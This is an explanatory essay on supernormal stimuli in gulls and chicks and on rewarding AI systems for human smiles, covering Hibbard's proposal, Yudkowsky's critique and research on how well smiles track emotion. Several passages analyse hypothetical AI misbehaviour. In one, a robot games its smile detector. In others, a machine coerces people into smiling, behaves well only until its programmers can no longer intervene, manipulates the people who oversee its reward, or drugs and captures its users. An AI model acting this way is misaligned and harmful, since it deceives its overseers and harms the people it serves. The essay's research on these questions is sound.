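# Supernormal Stimuli and Social Rewards Triggered by Smiles, Faces and Cuteness

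## Instincts that respond to cues, and why a machine might be given one

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated signal that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural signal does. The best-known case involves gulls. A newly hatched lesser black-backed gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes how chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the end than at the bill, even though the rod provides no food.

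People respond to smiles, faces and infant features in roughly the way the chick responds to red, and some researchers would like to build artificial agents that respond this way too. Whether such an agent would care about people or only seek smiles depends on a few distinctions that are easiest to explain with the gull.

The red spot is a *cue*, a perceptible feature that an instinct (or, in a machine, a reward) responds to. The *underlying state* is whatever the cue normally indicates, which for the chick is a parent with food. The neural circuit that detects whether the cue is present, and how strongly, is a *cue detector*, and so is a program that scores photographs for smiles. The striped rod is a *supernormal stimulus* because it triggers a stronger response than a real bill does. A detector that responds to redness, contrast and thinness doesn't need to peak at a real bill's values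 to work in the nest, as long as nothing redder or thinner turns up there.

Pecking works well for gull chicks in the colony. Among yellow-legged gulls, the number of pecks is highly correlated with the rate of feeding, according to *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*. But a chick can peck without detecting any food. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman (1962) held cardboard heads in front of laughing gull chicks and concluded that the main visual trigger was the parent's bill, not the food.

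### Why evolution settles for cues

A gull chick has to beg long before it can know much. Yellow-legged gull chicks do not recognise their own parents until four or five days after hatching, according to *Corticosterone-implanted chicks transmit stress to parents and neighbors in a colonial seabird*. Genes can wire a circuit into the chick's nervous system that fires at something long, reddish and moving at eye level, but they cannot build in a thought like "my parent has food". That thought requires concepts of a parent, of food and of having, which an animal learns from experience, if at all.

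Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025). Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, and you feel hurt. Your understanding of the remark is a pattern of neural activity that formed during your lifetime, in a part of the brain that came without labels. Your genes were set before any of this, so they could not have connected that particular pattern to an inborn feeling of hurt. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. Any solution has to start from something that genes can specify, and a crude sensory pattern is the obvious candidate. The pattern can be very crude, as it is for goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. That object is nearly always their mother, but it can also be a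 boot or a box.

The argument assumes that this part of the brain learns its concepts from scratch, and Byrnes grants that a critic could reject that assumption. Some inborn detectors respond to more than coloured dots. Domestic chicks with no visual experience prefer a stuffed hen to one with its parts scrambled, and the experiments reviewed in *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects* trace this preference to the face-like arrangement of features. But the chicks are still responding only to a pattern, which even a stuffed hen has.

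*Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience* (Versace and de Bivort, 2026) models how newborn animals choose what to approach without any experience. The model predicts that inborn biases will favour cues that are common in the target and rare everywhere else, because such cues produce few *false positives* (responses to things that do not merit them).

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Say that one in ten of the objects near a chick is a bill worth pecking, and that 90 per cent of those bills are red. If 2 per cent of all other objects are red as well, the probability that a red object is a bill is

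0.09 / (0.09 + 0.018) ≈ 0.83.

Now take a commoner cue, paleness, and say that 90 per cent of bills have it but so does half of everything else. The probability that a pale object is a bill is then

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) ≈ 0.17.

*Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (Queen Mary University of London, 2026), which describes the same model, explains that reddish colour, upward movement and changes of speed together indicate a mother hen much better than any one of them alone.

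The 2 per cent figure, however, applies only to a nest where nobody makes red things on purpose. A zoologist who adds painted objects can change it to any value they choose.

### The innate releasing mechanism

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen did much to establish ethology, the scientific study of animal behaviour. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) reviewed the experiments of the time and concluded that innate reactions are always triggered by only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. Each reaction has its own sign stimuli, so he inferred that each also has its own mechanism in the central nervous system. This *innate releasing mechanism*, an idea that came from Lorenz, produces a ready-made reaction when the right features are present. Tinbergen did not claim to know why it depends on such simple features.

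An animal can evidently have both sharp senses and a crude detector, so poor senses don't explain these responses. A mother hen runs to a distressed chick when she hears it call from behind a screen, but does nothing when it struggles under a glass dome, where she can see it but not hear it. Male grayling butterflies chase paper females of any colour, and Tinbergen long took the species to be colour-blind, until tests on feeding butterflies showed a strong preference for yellow and blue. Similarly, a machine could be able to tell a living face from a drawing of one, while the detector that feeds its reward might not.

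Lorenz also strictly separated instinct from learning. As Brigandt explains in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz* (2004), Lorenz denied any transitions between the two, which contradicted every earlier account of instinct. This separation proved too strict. Tinbergen already cited experiments on a cichlid fish in which a male reared alone would court a silvery ball, whereas males reared among their own kind courted only live females. The summary of Hailman's *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969) describes the gull chick's instinct as not fully developed at birth and strongly affected by experience. By the time Ross-Smith reviewed the field, ethologists had largely abandoned the innate releasing mechanism in favour of a more flexible account that included both genes and learning.

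Much of the evidence for learning comes from gull chicks. After several days of food rewards, a chick will peck most at a model it did not at first find especially attractive. A black-headed gull chick reared by kittiwakes had the pecking preferences of a kittiwake within three days. But training works only on models that already draw some pecking from an inexperienced chick. So the older idea that simple features trigger responses still holds for the first responses, which learning then sharpens or redirects.

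A chick can learn that a model is useless because pecking at it brings no food. This learning relies on a signal, food, that is separate from the cue that triggers pecking. If the cue were itself the reward, the chick would have no separate signal to learn from.

### When the cue becomes the reward

A learning agent is an animal or program that changes its behaviour in response to the results. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies such programs, a *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens to the agent into a signal, usually a number, which the agent learns to increase. Engineers write the reward function for a program. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that an animal's reward function ultimately comes from evolution.

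An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains that animals get intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and social bonding because survival and reproduction come far too late to teach a young animal anything. The hard-wired part of the brain needs its own senses to trigger these rewards. In mammals, one of them is the superior colliculus, a mostly inborn visual system that can pick out motion, faces and threats before the rest of the brain has learned what a face looks like.

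Engineers face the same difficulty as the genome. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a designer has to translate an abstract goal into a concrete, quantifiable reward. A designer who wants a machine to make people happy could score the upturn of the mouth in a camera image, but the image doesn't contain the happiness itself. The problem is sharpest for intrinsic reward, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as reward that depends only on what the agent observes and makes no use of hidden properties of its environment. Another person's mood is hidden in this sense, so an intrinsic reward can respond only to observable signs of it.

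A *social reward* is a part of the reward function that responds to other individuals' expressions, feelings or approval. A social reward that responds to expressions contains a cue detector, and that detector will have weak spots.

In the gull experiments, the experimenter makes the fake cue. The chick responds to the striped rod but does not try to produce more of them, so the exploitation comes from others. A learning agent with a social reward, unlike the chick, can learn to make the fake cue itself and so exploit its own detector.

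Normally a person's happiness causes a smile, the smile triggers the detector, and the detector triggers the reward. Let H be the person's happiness and D the detector's output. The designer wants the agent to choose actions that raise the expected value of H, but the agent learns to choose actions that raise the expected value of D. The two aims coincide as long as D can rise only because H has risen, and they diverge once some available action can raise D without first raising H.

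Suppose a household robot earns one point for every smile its detector reports (the numbers are again invented). Tidying the house takes an hour and earns ten smiles from the owner. Propping a photograph of a smiling face in front of its own camera takes a minute, and if the detector reports once a second, the photograph earns 3,600 points an hour from then on. The robot can learn to do this without intending to deceive anybody, because it tries things and learning strengthens whatever scored well.

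To exploit a receiver, someone else must find its weak spot and have a reason to use it. The receiver may also learn to stop responding, as when a chick gives up on a model that never feeds it. In self-exploitation, the receiver finds the weak spot through its own learning, and we should expect a more capable agent to find it sooner. The agent also sees nothing wrong, since its reward is higher than ever.

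The same machine can have both problems. An owner might exploit the robot by feigning delight to get extra work out of it. Teaching the robot to recognise feigned delight would protect it from that owner, but it would still have a strong incentive to look for whatever its detector still accepts as delight.

### Why anyone would want a social reward

The practical appeal of having a machine learn from faces and voices is that they provide plenty of feedback. People smile, frown, sigh and change their tone of voice all day without being asked, and these expressions give at least some information about how they are doing, whereas few people would fill in a questionnaire every ten minutes. The machine could also learn things that nobody thought to put in its instructions, such as that it is standing too close.

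The more ambitious reason is that human kindness may grow from rewards of this kind. Byrnes argues that the drive to feel liked and admired is inborn because it shows up very early in children, seems to exist across cultures, and appears to be nearly absent in some psychopaths. If inherited reward circuits lead people to care about one another, engineers who understood those circuits might give a machine something similar. Byrnes urges neuroscientists to work out the circuits for that purpose. The Asterisk essay also expresses hope that a well-chosen set of inborn rewards could start a machine off towards prosocial motives and away from selfish ones, but it concedes that the details of the underlying theory of the brain are far from validated.

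A faithful copy of human social instincts would not guarantee a kind machine, because on Byrnes's own account the machinery that lets one person register another's feelings serves envy and schadenfreude as well as sympathy. Natural selection does not especially favour kindness either. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes simulated animals whose reward functions evolve. "Social reward" here has the looser sense of a reward tied to others of one's own kind. One lineage of prey came to rely on grouping for defence, another relied more on individual escape, and the two coexisted. The predators mostly evolved positive social rewards too, plausibly because following another predator leads to more prey.

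A social reward is therefore only as good as the events that trigger it. Building one takes several steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

1. State the failure to prevent, which is an agent that produces smiles with no happiness behind them.
2. Check what the cue says, since no detector can recover a feeling that the face does not show.
3. Find where a cue detector can be beaten, starting from what animal experiments have already found.
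4. Learn from the exploitation of cuteness, where the detector under attack is a human one.
5. Decide what the reward should read, whether that is the expression itself or something closer to the feeling.
6. Protect the reward, both by making the detector harder to fool and by removing what the agent gains from producing the signal itself.
7. Train the agent and test it, above all in situations where faking would pay.

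## The proposal to reward a machine for human smiles, and the argument against it

The best-known plan for a machine with a social reward came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years and far more intelligent ones soon after. He proposed to give these machines good values, in two steps, instead of controlling them with rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Rules are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A machine that learns needs some values to reinforce its behaviour anyway.

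1. Train relatively simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness rewards them and human unhappiness punishes them.

The first step produces a cue detector, and the second turns its output into a reward function. After that, the detector stays fixed while the machine it rewards keeps learning.

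Hibbard wanted machines not only to count smiles but also to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as values. He warned against relying on one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. These additions help, but a machine can check its predictions of happiness only against the detector's later readings, so an error in the detector would spread to the predictions.

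Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the plan as an example of technical failure in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He circulated a draft in 2006, and Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, quotes its central question of whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if a network trained to recognise smiling faces were hard-wired into a superintelligence.

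The smiley-face galaxy objection involves at least three different problems, though people on both sides tend to argue about it as if there were only one. The detector can mistake a drawing for a smile. It can also correctly detect a smile that has no happiness behind it, or happiness that the person would have refused. Preventing one of these problems may not prevent the others.

### Drawings that count as smiles

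Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) starts with an old story about tanks, which he says may or may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had kept out of the training. But when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The 100 extra photographs had the same difference in weather, so testing on them did not reveal the mistake.

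Yudkowsky then imagines a machine that learns what a smile is from eleven pictures and is later given eleven more, some showing things that did not exist during its training. He gives only the labels, and the two rules in this table are one simple way to produce them.

| Pictures | When the machine sees them | Rule A: a person smiling | Rule B: anything shaped like a smiling face |
|---|---|---|---|
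| Three smiles | Training | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns | Training | No | No |
| Two cats, a boat and a car | Training | No | No |
| A fourth smile | Later | Smile | Smile |
| Two frowns and two cats | Later | No | No |
| Two galaxies and two nanofactories | Later | No | No |
| Two molecular smiley faces | Later | No | Smile |

The rules agree on every training picture, so checking the machine against the training set cannot show which one it has learned. They differ only on the molecular smiley faces, which the machine did not see until later.

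The problem arises even for pictures with only two pixels, each black or white. There are four possible pictures, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels three of the pictures, two ways of sorting still fit the labels, and they differ on the fourth. With N possible pictures and n labelled ones, 2^(N − n) ways of sorting remain, and any given unlabelled picture counts as a smile in exactly half of them. For black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, N is 2^65,536, so any practical training set can label only a negligible fraction of the possible pictures.

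Labels alone therefore give a learner no information about a picture it has not seen. The learner also needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the labels over others. Every program that learns has one, and so does the gull chick that pecks at a striped rod.

Yudkowsky adds that the boundary people want is odd because it depends on what they care about. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone designing a reward for a superintelligence would not want a painted smile to count. Other cases raise questions that never affected the labels. Photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

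This failure can happen only if the detector accepts something the designer would exclude, the agent can make that thing more easily than it can make people smile, and it is too late for anyone to correct the detector. If any of these conditions does not hold, the result is an ordinary bug, which somebody notices and fixes.

### Smiles with no happiness behind them

Suppose the first step works perfectly, and the detector counts every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. Yudkowsky argues that the machine would seem to work well at first, because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but that a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies.

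The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it complies by stimulating the part of the brain that controls them instead. In both cases, the smiles are unrelated to how people feel.

A machine rewarded for human smiles could earn its reward without making people happy, even if its smile detector had no flaws. This requires only that smiles can have causes other than happiness and that the machine can bring about one of those causes. People smile out of politeness every day, so the first condition holds, though how often smiles mislead is a question for experiments. A machine could meet the second condition without nanotechnology, for example if a household robot refused to serve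 dinner until everyone at the table smiled.

A reader's comment under the essay argues that a machine that values smiles in proportion to their number would behave well early on mainly to keep its programmers from interfering. The few smiles it got by pleasing them would be trivial next to the number it could produce later.

Suppose honest service earns 100 smiles a day, or 36,500 a year, and a smile factory would make a million a day, or 365 million a year. If showing its preference early would lower the machine's chance of getting the factory by one percentage point, the expected loss for a single year of production would be 3.65 million smiles, as much as a hundred years of honest service earns. A machine that could do this calculation would serve honestly until the factory was ready, and the programmers would learn very little from its good record. It would be much safer to have a machine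 that could not do the calculation, because it might try something disturbing in front of them.

### Happiness that people would refuse

An obvious remedy is to reward the machine for happiness itself, if a detector could somehow measure it. Another reader of the essay thought the smiley-face galaxy was needlessly implausible and offered a better example, in which the machine puts a drug in the water supply that makes everyone deeply content.

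Loosemore (2014) collects other versions in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* to attack them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that a computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a superintelligence that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

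In these cases the detector registers happiness and the people really are happy. Calling the result a failure assumes that people want something besides feeling good, such as friends, achievements or a say in what happens to their brains. Most people believe this. A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure has value in itself, would have to say the jars are fine or object to something incidental, such as how long they will last.

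A designer could instead define happiness more broadly, so that people count as happy only if they would endorse their lives on reflection. People in jars might then not count as happy. But reflective endorsement is much harder to recognise than a good mood, and people already disagree about which pleasures amount to real happiness. The broader the definition, the greater the risk that the detector learns a different one from the same examples. In the wiki entry *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes how this conversation tends to go. The proposal moves from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and with each change it is less convincing that a machine could "just maximise" the target.

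### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard thought the smiley-face galaxy scenario contradicted itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He argued that even simple networks can learn that difference, and that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build recognition systems that outperform any human.

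This is a good reply to the worry about drawings. A designer can put thousands of smiley faces in the training set, labelled as non-smiles, together with masks, dolls and statues. Recognition is also a skill like any other, and it would be odd if it did not improve while every other skill did.

Yudkowsky answered in two emails. In the first, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he wrote that the machine *is* its code, so nobody hands it the code to look over and return if it does the wrong thing. The second, sent six days later, separates two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A program can easily tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but deciding which of them to call a smile takes information that is in neither picture. A neural network the size of a planet, given the same tank photographs, would still have learned to recognise clouds. If the researchers had wanted a cloud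 detector, a network that learned to find tanks would have looked just as stupid to them.

Yudkowsky is right that more computing power doesn't determine where the boundary should be. But Hibbard could accept this and still say that competent designers would draw it well, either by anticipating the awkward cases or by settling them as they come up. Their real disagreement is over how many awkward cases a designer will miss, and whether anyone can still correct the machine when one appears.

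By then Hibbard had changed his design to allow for correction. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he grants that supervised learning could produce fixed abilities to recognise people and their happiness, but considers it safer to let these abilities keep changing as the world does. He describes two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by happiness as the first set defines it. The reward gives heavy weight to long-term happiness, and more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. It may also keep counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that the machine gains nothing by killing unhappy people.

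In their emails, Hibbard said he no longer supported the hard-wiring and asked Yudkowsky to criticise the newer version. Yudkowsky saw no important difference. He thought that instead of tiny faces, the machine would mass-produce tiny speakers that played sounds of approval.

That is too hasty, because the new design would let people object the first time a molecular smiley face turned up, and the recogniser would learn from the objection. The tank network lacked this continual correction. The emphasis on long-term happiness also rules out a drug that gives a week of bliss followed by years of misery, though it would allow one that worked for life.

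The amendment has two weaknesses of its own. First, it is circular, because the recogniser determines who counts as human, and the agreement of those humans then reinforces the recogniser. If it ever classified realistic dolls as human, their responses would help determine what counts as happiness. Second, the acting part is reinforced by whatever the recogniser classifies as happiness, so it gains whenever people accept a looser definition, and it can flatter, pressure or wear down the people who are supposed to keep the definition accurate. Hibbard's later designs, which judge an outcome from the perspective of humans at a different time, make this manipulation harder.

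### Knowing the difference

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took up Hibbard's point in the comments under *Magical Categories*. He agreed that a goal of maximising happy faces is too shallow to capture what the designer intends. But he thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep, reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people. It might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but it wouldn't do so by accident.

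Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the right one for a given example, since an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an item for sale. He also pointed out that Legg's argument counts against Hibbard's plan. A machine rewarded for faces will keep pursuing them even if it can clearly distinguish faces from happiness.

Suppose a machine earns one point per smile and predicts the results of its actions perfectly. In a hypothetical case, cooking dinner for four people would make them happy and produce four smiles, while threatening them until they smile would make them miserable and produce forty. The machine would choose the threats because they earn more points. Its score counts only smiles, so even a perfect prediction of the people's misery would not affect the choice.

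Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) includes a later version of Yudkowsky's argument. He appeals to Hume's Law, the principle that facts alone never settle what one ought to do, and concludes that cognitive power doesn't by itself stop a machine from filling the galaxy with smiley faces.

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, thinks all this depends on a bad picture of how a mind works. He notes that programmers could add checking code, which compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but objected that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first.

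Loosemore also accuses his opponents of a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that any superintelligence would know that its concepts are fuzzy, that its probabilities can be wrong and that limited resources force it to cut its reasoning short. If it still carried out a plan that horrified its makers despite knowing this, it would be contradicting itself. He thinks that only rigid, logic-based designs could behave like that, and points out that no such design has come close to general intelligence, whereas humans, who have it, think by weighing many weak constraints at once.

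The question about checking code is fair, because a rule that no plan goes ahead without prior approval is different from a goal of maximising approval, and the rewiring story is an objection only to the goal. The charge of infallibility is weaker. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's paper, one participant replies that a machine can accept that its beliefs may be wrong without doubting its goal. If the goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a set of examples, the programmers' protests are not evidence that the chemistry fails to match.

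Loosemore's seven billion human minds are evidence for both sides. Saccharin still tastes sweet to people who know it has no calories, so knowledge does not automatically correct an inborn reward. But people can also act against a reward they disapprove of, as when they give up smoking, probably because other rewards, some of them social, compete with it. A machine rewarded only for smiles would have no competing rewards.

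Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a further argument about the order of events in a later comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He conceded that a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values may make no sense, but a machine could be smart enough to program something smarter than itself and still be too dumb to understand those values. The programmers have to give the first machine its goals before its smarter successor exists, so they cannot ask the successor how to do it. Once built, the successor may understand exactly what the programmers meant but have no reason to act on it.

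### After deep learning

This order of events now looks less likely. By 2026 ordinary AI models recognise smiles, spot forced ones in context and discuss what makes a life go well. They can explain why a galaxy of molecular smiley faces would make nobody happy. Designers can use this understanding while they can still choose a machine's reward, which is more or less what Hibbard expected.

Later results have weakened a related argument in Yudkowsky's essay. It mocked the hope of getting friendliness from labelled examples, comparing this to training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now evaluates positions with a neural network that learned from examples. In Go, DeepMind found that a network from its AlphaGo system, choosing moves without any search, won 85 per cent of its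 games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move. A vast number of rules still fit the data, but this only shows that a learner needs a good inductive bias, and the biases of large neural networks turned out to be far better than the essay led readers to expect.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made a broader argument from computer-generated faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Nobody ever wrote down what a human face looks like in enough detail for a machine to draw one, yet generated faces look like people. If concepts learned from examples tended to leave out something vital, we would expect those faces to lack noses sometimes. Human values are also complex and hard to write down, and perhaps machines can learn them in the same way.

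Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the proper test would be to ask such a system for the most face-like thing possible. Whether this differs from asking for a face depends on how the program works. A face generator turns random numbers into a picture that resembles its training photographs. Setting all the numbers to zero, their most probable value, still gives an ordinary face. A face classifier takes in any picture and scores how face-like it is. Adjusting a picture to maximize this score tends to produce a nightmarish pattern, because some possible pictures score higher than any real face.

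The two methods can also work together. Let s be the classifier's score for a picture and p the probability that a generator trained on photographs would produce it, and choose the picture with the highest value of

s + w log p,

where w is the weight given to looking normal. Say that an ordinary face has s = 5 and log p = −10, while a weird pattern has s = 12 and log p = −60 (invented numbers again). If w is 0, the pattern wins by 12 to 5. If w is 0.5, the face scores 0 and the pattern −18, so the face wins easily.

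Defenders of Grace's point can say that a sensible machine would plan in this second way, staying close to plans that people might have made. But log p penalises every unusual plan, including good ones such as the first plan to cure a disease.

Grace's argument is good evidence that a machine can learn what happiness looks like. Hibbard's plan requires more, because a learning agent will search for whatever raises its reward. If a designer asks a modern model "Is this person happy?" thousands of times a day and rewards an agent for each yes, the model becomes the cue detector. It then has to be right about both ordinary people in ordinary situations and the strangest situations the agent can bring about.

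How hard the agent will search is less certain. A reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, so an agent that earned its smiles by being helpful might develop a habit of helping and no interest in the detector. Some critics of Yudkowsky think present-day language models are like this, and the models' behaviour often fits that description. This possibility is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a social reward, but the reward alone doesn't guarantee it. The dinner-table robot might discover that threats work before it had learned a better habit.

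In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares draw a gloomier conclusion from the gap between reward and goal. They imagine Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to delight its users. In the simplest version of the story, training succeeds and Mink comes to value exactly its users' delight. Once it is powerful enough, it keeps people drugged and captive, since free people are harder to delight. In another version, training gives Mink a slightly different preference, which had matched users' delight only because the users were human. Mink then replaces them with artificial conversation partners that take fewer resources to please.

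## How well smiles and other expressions track feelings

Before rewarding a machine for smiles, a designer should find out how closely smiles track happiness when nobody is trying to manipulate them. The designer needs to know both how often happy people smile and how often smiling people are happy, because these rates can differ widely. If happy people smiled once a day and nobody else smiled, a smile would be perfect evidence of happiness, but a machine that relied on smiles would miss nearly all happiness.

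Let h be the share of people who are happy, a the probability that a happy person smiles, and b the probability that anyone else does. The probability that a smiling person is happy is then

ha / (ha + (1 − h)b).

Psychologists have focused mainly on measuring a. Most published studies do not report b, the rate of false positives, though the formula requires both.

### How often happy people smile

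*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial expression, which people reliably make when they feel the emotion and rarely make otherwise. In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to evoke an emotion, ask them how they feel and record how their faces move. In a statistical summary of 76 such studies, with 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion.

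Results outside the laboratory are similar. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which involves the eyes as well as the mouth. Interaction with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) describes the same pattern in bowlers and Olympic gold medallists. Bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins, even after a good throw, but often smiled when they turned to their friends. During the award ceremony, the medallists smiled when interacting with other people but hardly at all while waiting behind the podium or watching the flags.

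Being around other people therefore produces smiles that happiness alone does not. An agent rewarded for smiles would have a reason to interrupt someone reading contentedly, because a polite smile would earn more reward than a happy but unsmiling face.

Researchers using other methods have found much more smiling. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and recall occasions when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. Software detected a smile in 89 per cent of the clips for amusement and 83 per cent for elation, and the published figures imply that about 74 per cent of all the clips contained one. Smiling was a distinguishing feature of only eight of the emotions, which did not include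 gratitude, hope, pride or relief. The study included no unpleasant emotions, so it cannot show how often unhappy people smile.

Much of the difference between the judo fighters and the Dutch speakers probably arises because the researchers counted different things. The judo studies counted a particular kind of smile, whereas the Dutch study counted any smile at the moment someone judged most expressive. A household robot would watch people all day, including the many hours when they are happy but their faces show little.

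### Researchers who find more regularity

Durán and Fernández-Dols combined the available studies again in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The average effect size for an emotion occurring with its full predicted expression was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The intensity of the emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

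A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and objects that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement. The objection is fair for smiles, because *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found a strong link between smiling and amusement but only a low to moderate one between smiling and other positive emotions.

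The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings affect faces, but differences in reported feeling then account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in expression. That may be enough for testing a theory of emotion, but it is a poor basis for rewarding a machine for each smile. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes takes a similar view of the wider dispute. He thinks that Barrett and Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with universal expressions, are each right to reject a view that the other doesn't quite hold.

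The true link could also be stronger than these figures indicate. No objective measure reliably identifies an emotion, so researchers mostly compare faces with people's own reports of their feelings, and any errors in those reports weaken the correlation. Faces may also carry information that the six textbook expressions leave out. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan that used 45,231 videos of people's reactions. The experiment identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between the feelings people had. A system trained on similar data could pick up more information than a system that detects only an upturned mouth.

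### Differences between people

How readily people smile depends on more than happiness. *The Contingent Smile*, which combined 162 research reports, found that women smile more than men by 0.41 standard deviations. If smiling follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen woman smiles more than a randomly chosen man about 61 per cent of the time. The paper also predicted that the gap would vary with culture and age.

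There is little evidence from outside industrial societies. Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotions in small, remote communities. In the one study they found of posed faces in such a setting, members of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea showed how they would look in various stories, and American students watched videotapes of nine of them and guessed the emotion. The students were right about happiness 73 per cent of the time and about fear 18 per cent. This suggests that people far apart share some ideas about what a happy face looks like, but it does not show how often happy Fore people smile. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a later paper on how people interpret faces, reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

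A machine whose success is measured by counting smiles will score highest by serving the people who smile most readily. A designer could correct for this by comparing how often each person smiles with their usual rate.

### The Duchenne smile

The Duchenne smile, named after the nineteenth-century French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne, is the best-known candidate for a smile that is hard to fake. One muscle pulls up the corners of the mouth, while another, around the eye, lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin at the outer corners of the eyes. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) considered the movement of the muscle around the eye the best documented of several proposed signs of enjoyment. Studies had found it more often in situations designed to produce positive emotions than in those designed to produce negative ones.

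The Duchenne smile's reputation as an honest signal depends on the idea that few people can move the muscle around the eye at will. According to *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*, Frank and Ekman speculated that only about 20 per cent can. A later experiment by Gosselin and colleagues, cited in *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles*, put the figure at 60 per cent of adults.

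People also produce Duchenne smiles spontaneously when they aren't happy. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that these smiles often signal submission or friendliness. The textbook chapter *Measuring and Manipulating Emotions* describes a 2004 study by Bonanno and Keltner in which participants showed Duchenne smiles while talking about injustice, but not about happiness or pride.

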